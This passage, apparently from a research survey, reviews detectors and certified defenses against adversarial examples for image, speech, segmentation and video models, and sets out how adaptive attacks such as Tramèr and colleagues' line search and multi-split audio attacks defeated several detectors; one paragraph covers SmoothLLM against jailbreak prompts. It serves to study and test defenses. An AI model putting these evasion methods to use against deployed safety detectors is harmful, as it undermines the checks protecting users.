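| MNIST, adversarially trained | Carlini-Wagner | 2.6% | 2.0% | 39.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | OptMargin | 10.3% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
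| CIFAR-10 | OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 2.4% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | OptMargin | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

He and colleagues summarize these results with a worst-case accuracy, which assumes every input is the kind the detector handles worst. The best figures are 90.4% for MNIST (second row) and 96.4% for CIFAR-10 (last row). Against OptMargin, region classification scored at most 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10.

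The headline figures somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because He and colleagues picked the best combination of classifier and training attack after seeing the results. The MNIST detector also rejects almost one ordinary image in ten, far above the 1% false positive rate at which Carlini and Wagner ask authors to report results. The CIFAR-10 test began with only 100 examples, and the percentages in the last two rows are consistent with 83 usable ones. If so, the 3.6% represents three images, and the true rate could easily be as high as 10%.

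The detector's performance also depended heavily on which attack it was trained on. When trained only on the standard Carlini-Wagner attack, it missed 74.1% of OptMargin examples on the normally trained MNIST classifier. Even when trained on fast gradient examples, it missed 12.8% of them on MNIST and 32.9% on CIFAR-10, where it also rejected 20% of ordinary images. Fast gradient examples lie further past the boundary, so their surroundings look more like those of ordinary images.

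A preliminary test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, used only 350 images for training and 100 for testing. The detector made few errors on OptMargin, but on the fast gradient attack it rejected 39% of ordinary images and missed 41% of adversarial ones, which is not much better than guessing.

The method is also slow. A CIFAR-10 image took up to about 70 seconds on a 2016 graphics card. The search in each direction stops at the first boundary, so ordinary images, whose boundaries are far away, take the longest. A system that mostly receives ordinary images would need close to the maximum time for almost every input.

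Warren He and colleagues left open whether an attacker could produce adversarial examples with the same kind of decision boundaries around them as ordinary images. OptMargin does not settle this, because it is designed to evade region classification and does not take the boundary detector into account.

### Two checks that seemed to conflict

OptMargin moves an image away from the decision boundary. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), Yu, Hu and colleagues designed a detector that makes this riskier for the attacker. Its noise check adds random noise to the input and rejects it if the class probabilities change much. Its step check runs a gradient attack on the input and rejects it if the attack needs many steps to change the class.

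Ordinary photographs tend to pass both checks, since random noise rarely changes their label and a gradient attack changes it within a few steps. A low-confidence adversarial example fails the noise check. An OptMargin example can pass the noise check, but it fails the step check because it lies too deep inside the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues agree that the step check would have stopped the attack.

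Yu and colleagues wrote an adaptive attack with a separate term for each part of the detector, and let it change each pixel value by up to 0.1, which is often visible. In the worst case on ImageNet, the detector caught 49% of the adversarial images while rejecting 20% of ordinary ones. An earlier detector caught almost none under the same conditions. Attacks that passed the noise check tended to fail the step check, and vice versa, so Yu and colleagues concluded that making an attack better at passing one check made the other harder to pass.

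The detector did worse on CIFAR-10, catching 37% of adversarial examples at the same false positive rate, and Yu and colleagues advised against using it there. Their CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet one, and small images tend to lie further from a boundary relative to their size.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attack had failed because its four terms were too hard to minimize together. They also found that its code left out a standard step, taking the sign of the gradient. Without that step, the attack hardly changes the input when the classifier is confident, because the gradient can then be as small as 0.00001. The detector's step check had the same flaw, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance.

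Their replacement was much simpler. They made a high-confidence adversarial example and searched along the straight line between it and the original image. If a point failed only the step check, it was too deep inside the wrong class, so they moved back towards the original. If it failed only the noise check, they moved deeper. On CIFAR-10 this brought the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images. On ImageNet accuracy fell below 1%, and the detector again caught none.

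The two checks were compatible because they measure distance in different ways. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has about 150,000 pixel values. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value moves it an L2 distance of about 39, but only about 0.1 along any one direction. If a flat boundary lies 0.5 away, the noise would have to reach five standard deviations in that direction to cross it, which almost never happens. A gradient attack moves directly toward the boundary, so it only has to move the image 0.5. A point can therefore be safe from noise and still be close to a boundary, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly.

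The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked do not include the 2018 boundary detector. Their result does not automatically apply to it, because it examines a distribution of distances and neighbouring classes, while Yu and colleagues' detector compares a few numbers with thresholds. But the same line search would be a natural first attack. An image on that line has few boundaries nearby when it is deep inside the wrong class and many when it is at the edge, and some point in between may look ordinary to the detector.

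Researchers have continued to build detectors that use an input's surroundings. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022), for example, uses neighbourhood relations built with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images.

### From a vote to a guarantee

Later work used a different form of voting over noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, cite region classification as a similar technique without a guarantee. Their method adds Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value, and returns the class that the classifier most often gives to the noisy copies. Others had already proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen and colleagues proved the largest one possible when all that is known about the classifier is how often it gives each class.

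Suppose the classifier labels noisy copies of an image "truck" with probability p, which is more than half. An attacker shifts the image by δ, and the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The question is how far the share of "truck" answers can fall. Among all classifiers that give "truck" with probability p before the shift, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because the cloud then crosses it as fast as possible. The share left after the shift is

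Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed L2 radius is 0.64. No attack within that radius can change the vote, however much the attacker knows, because the proof holds even for the worst possible classifier.

The formula also helps explain why region classification was so easy to defeat. On CIFAR-10, the random points that region classification samples have a standard deviation of about 0.012 per pixel value. Gaussian noise of that size would guarantee a radius of only 0.036, even if 99.9% of the noisy copies received the same label. OptMargin moved the images an average L2 distance of 0.25, about seven times as far. A useful guarantee needs much more noise, and the classifier must then label very noisy images correctly.

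Noise on that scale reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images. The guarantee covered 37% of images at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change 1,000 pixel values by about 8 out of 255 each.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Instead, one has to classify many noisy copies of the input and calculate a value that p very probably exceeds. If 100 copies are all classified as "truck", p is above 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.9.

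### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Cleaning the noisy copies before classifying them greatly improved accuracy. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the noise with a diffusion model and then used an ordinary classifier. They guaranteed correct answers on 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, without training anything new.

The diffusion model does not estimate the noise perfectly, so the cleaned images differ from the ones the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that made these errors most harmful and trained the classifier on the results. They report the best guaranteed accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

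The amount of computation required remains the main obstacle. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that a tight guarantee typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model for each input. Their method runs the model once and approximates how noise would affect its output. It was up to 494 times faster on small devices, though its guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is.

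Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, save computation by weakening the guarantee. In effect they build a detector, which accepts an input if the prediction passes a quick test of stability and abstains otherwise. On average, at most 5% of inputs may pass the test after an attack has changed their label, but this is not guaranteed for any particular input. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, this method cut the number of runs per image from 2,000 to 51, while the share of images accepted fell from 70% to 56%. Even with full smoothing, a system that accepted only guaranteed inputs would reject 30% of images, far more than most detectors in this field are allowed to reject.

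Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take a rival approach that needs no noise. In *LipNeXt*, they build networks whose output never changes by more than the input does. If the winning class leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it, and a single run is enough to establish this with certainty. Their largest model, with two billion parameters, guarantees correct answers on 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1. This is eight points better than earlier networks of this type, but well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached with smoothing in 2019.

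In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended smoothing to models that take both images and text as input and produce text. They found that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with little loss.

SmoothLLM defends language models against prompts designed to get around their safety rules. It alters characters in copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that such an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success rate falls gradually as more characters change, and replaced the assumption with one that allows a small remaining chance of success. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which holds for any classifier, the revised guarantee depends on how the attacks measured so far behave.

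## Checking consistency in speech, segmented images and video

Li's third approach relies on knowledge about a particular kind of data, whereas measuring local dimension and searching for decision boundaries work with any kind. For example, the opening words of a sentence stay the same when someone hears only its first half, and a street looks much the same in two overlapping photographs. An attack tuned to the whole input may not work on part of it, so a detector can look for inconsistent results.

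Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tested consistency checking on speech in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, presented at ICLR in 2019. They argued that defenses designed for images would probably keep their weaknesses when applied to audio, and that defenses built on a property specific to the data had a better chance against attackers who knew about the defense. They also suggested video, which has structure in both space and time, as another case.

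### Cleaning the recording

They first tested four defenses that clean a recording before the recognizer transcribes it. Quantization rounds each value in the sound wave to the nearest multiple of a fixed number, such as 256. Smoothing replaces each value with the average or median of its neighbours, and downsampling discards half the values and reconstructs them from the rest. The fourth was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a recording and rebuilds it.

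The main attack was a speech version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for quiet noise that makes the recognizer output a phrase of the attacker's choice. Yang and colleagues measured the damage by the word error rate, which is the number of words to replace, delete or insert to correct a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct version. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the attack raised the rate from 3% to 103% (extra words can push it above 100%). Rounding to multiples of 256 lowered the rate under attack to 29% and barely affected ordinary recordings. The autoencoder lowered the rate under attack only to 99% and raised the rate on ordinary recordings to 30%.

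They then adapted the attack to each of the first three defenses, and it succeeded on 90 to 100% of recordings but needed louder noise. Against median smoothing on LibriSpeech, the noise rose by 12 decibels, about fourfold in amplitude. Against quantization, it rose by 25 decibels, about 18-fold, partly because this version of the attack could only add multiples of 256.

### Comparing half a recording with the whole

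The detector transcribes the first part of a recording, usually half, and then the whole. It cuts the full transcript to the length of the partial one and rejects the recording if the word error rate between them is too high. The table shows one ordinary recording and three adversarial ones from the paper, with the full transcripts cut to the same number of words as the partial ones.

| Recording | Start of the full transcript | Transcript of the first half | Word error rate |
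|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | then good bye said the rats | then good bye said the raps | 17% |
| Adversarial, short phrase | hey google | he is | 100% |
| Adversarial, medium phrase | this is an | thes on adequate | 100% |
| Adversarial, long phrase | hey google please | he goes cancer | 100% |

The recognizer, DeepSpeech, processes a recording in both directions, so its output at each moment also depends on later sound. The attack tunes its noise to the full recording, so cutting the recording in half removes some of the context the noise relies on. Ordinary speech remains recognizable after the cut.

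With the split at one half, the detector had an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice, a set of recordings by volunteers, and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. A small neural network that Yang and colleagues trained directly on adversarial and ordinary recordings reached only 0.712 and 0.645. Transcribing the first four fifths of each recording and counting wrong characters instead of words raised the detector's AUC to 0.969.

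The detector also caught every sample the researchers tested from CommanderSong, an attack that hides spoken commands in popular songs. This result is hard to interpret because they didn't report how often the detector flagged unaltered songs, which a speech recognizer may transcribe inconsistently anyway. They left out one-second voice commands, which are too short to have much structure over time.

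### The original adaptive tests

Yang and colleagues designed three attacks on the detector. The segment attack added noise only to the first part of the recording, to try to make the recognizer transcribe that part and the whole recording consistently. It succeeded on one of the 50 recordings (2%) from each dataset.

The concatenation attack altered the two parts separately and then joined them, but it failed. In one example, the parts were transcribed separately as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but when joined they were transcribed as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift". A second version, which put the whole phrase in the first part and altered the rest to be transcribed as silence, also failed.

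The combination attack optimized both transcripts at once:

‖δ‖² + c · [ ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ) ]

Here δ is the noise, t is the target phrase, and the subscript k marks the first part of the recording or phrase. The loss ℓ falls as the recognizer's output approaches its target. When the attacker and defender both split the recording in half, the detector's AUC fell to 0.607, not much better than guessing. The AUC was 0.957 when the defender split at two thirds instead.

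Yang and colleagues therefore proposed that the defender choose the split at random, between 20% and 80% of the recording. An attacker can respond by preparing for several splits at once. The AUCs by word error rate were:

| Splits the attacker prepared for | Defender splits at 1/2 | Defender splits at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
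| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.873 |

They concluded that the random split appeared robust in all cases, and that attacks became less effective as attackers prepared for more splits. The second conclusion holds against a fixed split, but against the random split the attack improved with each additional split the attackers prepared for. The main results stop at three splits, where the AUC is 0.785, and the lower AUCs are in the appendix.

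### An attack that should have succeeded

Tramèr and colleagues thought the combination attack was almost exactly the right one, but were confident that something had gone wrong in running it. Like the adaptive test of LID, the attack often failed despite having no limit on distortion, even though an ordinary recording of a person saying the target phrase would usually have been transcribed correctly and passed the detector.

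They wrote their own version of the attack. If the recognizer outputs five characters for the first part of the recording, the attack pushes those towards the first five characters of the target phrase. It doesn't push them towards the current full transcript, because that transcript keeps changing during the search and the two goals would conflict. The attack does this for the first quarter, half and three quarters of the recording at once, which was also enough for the random splits in between.

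The new attack fooled both the recognizer and the detector every time. Its median distortion, measured as the largest change to any value in the sound wave, was 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps, compared with 41 for fooling the recognizer alone. Fooling the detector as well therefore required noise about 12% larger, or one decibel louder.

Tramèr and colleagues could not establish why the original test had failed, because its code was not public. They suspected the underlying attack program, which tightens the limit on distortion after each success and is hard to debug. Yang and colleagues had expected the detector to be difficult to attack because comparing two transcripts gives no useful gradient. An attacker doesn't need that gradient, since the target phrase already determines what both transcripts should be.

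### Errors without a target phrase

A different attack evaded the detector without being designed to. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, wanted to help dissidents escape automated surveillance of phone calls. Their attack breaks speech into its component frequencies, deletes the weakest and rebuilds the sound. People can still follow the speech, but the recognizer makes mistakes. The attacker cannot choose the mistakes, but doesn't need to choose them to escape surveillance.

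They tested the temporal dependency detector with Google's speech recognizer, starting with 266 altered recordings and 534 ordinary ones. They discarded the 20% of altered recordings for which the recognizer returned no text, which the detector would have accepted as perfectly consistent. The AUC on the remaining recordings was 0.527.

The result suggests that the detector responds to the inconsistency created by forcing a particular phrase onto a recording. When an attack damages each sound locally, the recognizer may make the same mistake whether it transcribes half the recording or all of it.

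### Later speech detectors

In *WaveGuard* (2021), Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues returned to transformations such as quantization and downsampling, but used them to detect attacks. Their detector transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and rejects the recording if the transcripts differ too much. Against Carlini-Wagner attacks made without knowledge of the detector, it had an AUC of at least 0.99 with each of the five transformations they tried.

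Their adaptive attack required both transcripts to match the target phrase. It reduced the AUC to 0.11 for quantization, 0.31 for downsampling and 0.45 for filtering, with an average distortion of at most 342. Two other transformations were harder to defeat. One keeps only the loudness of each frequency band, on a scale modelled on human hearing, and rebuilds the sound from that. The other, linear predictive coding, describes the sound through a simple model of the human vocal tract. Defeating them took clearly audible noise, with average distortions of 2,461 and 2,167, compared with 81 for an undefended recognizer.

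These two detectors forced the attacker to make the noise more than 25 times larger, while temporal dependency forced a 12% increase. The comparison is rough, because Hussain and colleagues attacked their own defense and Tramèr and colleagues attacked someone else's. But Hussain and colleagues did continue until the attack succeeded. Their first attack on linear predictive coding used a crude approximation of the gradient, and the detector caught every example even when the noise was louder than the speech, so they wrote a better attack.

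*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) instead uses the recognizer's uncertainty. At each step, a recognizer assigns a probability to every possible letter or word fragment. When it is confident, one option gets nearly all the probability and the middle-ranked option gets almost none. The simplest version of DistriBlock averages the middle-ranked option's probability over the recording and rejects the recording if that average would be unusual for ordinary speech.

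They compared this version with temporal dependency on seven recognizers, covering English, German, Italian and Mandarin. The average AUCs were:

| Attack | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.953 | 0.989 |
| Carlini-Wagner, compared with noisy ordinary recordings | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| Many-step gradient attack, no target phrase | 0.743 | 0.866 |
| Genetic algorithm, no target phrase | 0.550 | 0.597 |
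| Abdullah and colleagues' attack | 0.783 | 0.898 |

Temporal dependency worked well in languages and on recognizers that Yang and colleagues had not tested, as long as the attack aimed for a target phrase and did not account for the defense. In Pizarro and colleagues' test, it did better against Abdullah and colleagues' attack than it had in Abdullah and colleagues' own test. This may be because Pizarro and colleagues used a strong version of the attack, in which the change to the audio was only 6 to 7 decibels quieter than the speech.

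Against attacks without a target phrase, both detectors would be less useful in practice than their AUCs suggest. Pizarro and colleagues set thresholds with the aim of catching at least half of the adversarial recordings. At those thresholds, on average across the three attacks of this kind, temporal dependency rejected 52% of ordinary recordings and this version of DistriBlock rejected 49%.

DistriBlock also failed against its designers' adaptive attack, which reduced its accuracy to 45%, slightly worse than guessing. The attack made the recordings much noisier, so Pizarro and colleagues added a second check that filters out noise and compares the transcripts before and after filtering. Together with the simplest version of DistriBlock, this check reached 92% accuracy, but the attack had not taken the filter into account. When Hussain and colleagues attacked their own filtering detector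 with full knowledge of it, they needed an average distortion of 92, barely more than the 81 needed with no defense.

### Overlapping patches of a street scene

Li and colleagues had already applied the same idea to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image as, for example, road, car or pedestrian. A pixel's label depends on its surroundings, so a model might label the same pixel differently when it sees a different part of the scene. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) found that these differences occur mainly at the edges of objects in ordinary images, but are much more widespread in adversarial ones.

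Their detector picks two overlapping patches at random, each 512 pixels square, with one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction. It segments the patches separately and compares the labels in the overlap. For each class, it divides the number of pixels with that label in both patches by the number with it in at least one. If 800 pixels are "road" in both and another 200 are "road" in only one, the score for "road" is 0.8. The detector averages the scores over the classes, repeats the procedure for several pairs of patches and rejects the image if the overall average is too low.

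Xiao and colleagues tested the consistency check on two driving-scene datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, against two attacks that make a model output a segmentation chosen by the attacker. The chosen segmentations included the outline of Hello Kitty and a real street without cars. The AUC against one of the attacks on Cityscapes was 92 to 97% with a single pair of patches, and it was 100% against both attacks with five or more pairs.

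A simpler detector, which blurs the image and checks whether the segmentation changes, did about as well until the attacker accounted for the blur. Its AUC then fell to zero for some targets, meaning that every adversarial image looked more consistent than every ordinary one. The adaptive attack on the patch detector tried to produce the target segmentation on both the whole image and new random patches at each step. The patch detector's AUC stayed close to 100% on Cityscapes and at 90% or above on BDD100K when it used at least five pairs of patches.

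Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the enormous number of possible patches. Their attack did beat the blur detector, so it could work at least against a fixed operation. But they capped the distortion at 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 15 out of 255, and stopped after about 300 steps, three times the usual number. It would have been useful to test an attack without those limits. Without the distortion cap, a solution certainly exists for the street without cars, because the attacker could substitute the photograph that the target segmentation came from.

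The choice of targets may also have favoured the detector. Making the segmentation of a street scene look like Hello Kitty requires false labels almost everywhere. An attack that erased one distant pedestrian would leave most of the image consistent, and many random patches would not include the altered area.

They also found that adversarial images made for one segmentation model rarely fooled another, even when the two differed only in their random starting weights. Adversarial images did transfer between image classifiers with the same designs. An attacker without access to the target model may therefore find segmentation harder to attack, even if no detector is used.

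### Predicting a video frame from earlier ones

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019), which Li co-authored, extended the idea to video. Its detector estimates the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one, meaning how far each pixel has moved. It then adds a little random noise to these movements and applies them to the earlier frame to predict the current one. The model processes both the real and the predicted frame, and the detector rejects the real one if the outputs differ too much.

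The method works for any task whose outputs can be compared, and Xiao and colleagues applied it to segmentation, object detection, human pose estimation and action recognition. Against attacks that altered each frame separately, the AUC was between 97% and 100% on the first three tasks. Altering the earlier frames as well made little difference, probably because noise tuned to one frame stops working once the frame's pixels have moved.

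Stronger attacks were harder to detect. For object detection with one earlier frame, the AUC fell from 98.3% to 83.5% as the permitted pixel change grew from 2 to 32 out of 255. Using five earlier frames raised the AUC for the largest change to about 95%. *AdvIT* takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, which its designers describe as real time, but a video with 30 frames per second allows only 0.033 seconds per frame.

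In the adaptive attack, the attacker tried to fool the model on both the real and the predicted frame, averaging over 30 random draws of the noise at each step, but the detection rate stayed almost the same. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested did not include this detector or the one for segmentation, so their result for speech does not show whether these two would fail.

As formulated, the adaptive attack on video can change only the current frame, while the predicted frame consists of pixels from earlier ones. This puts the attacker at a considerable disadvantage, because they can influence the prediction only by distorting the motion estimate. An attacker who controls the whole video could optimize several frames together, so that the noise moves with the objects it covers.
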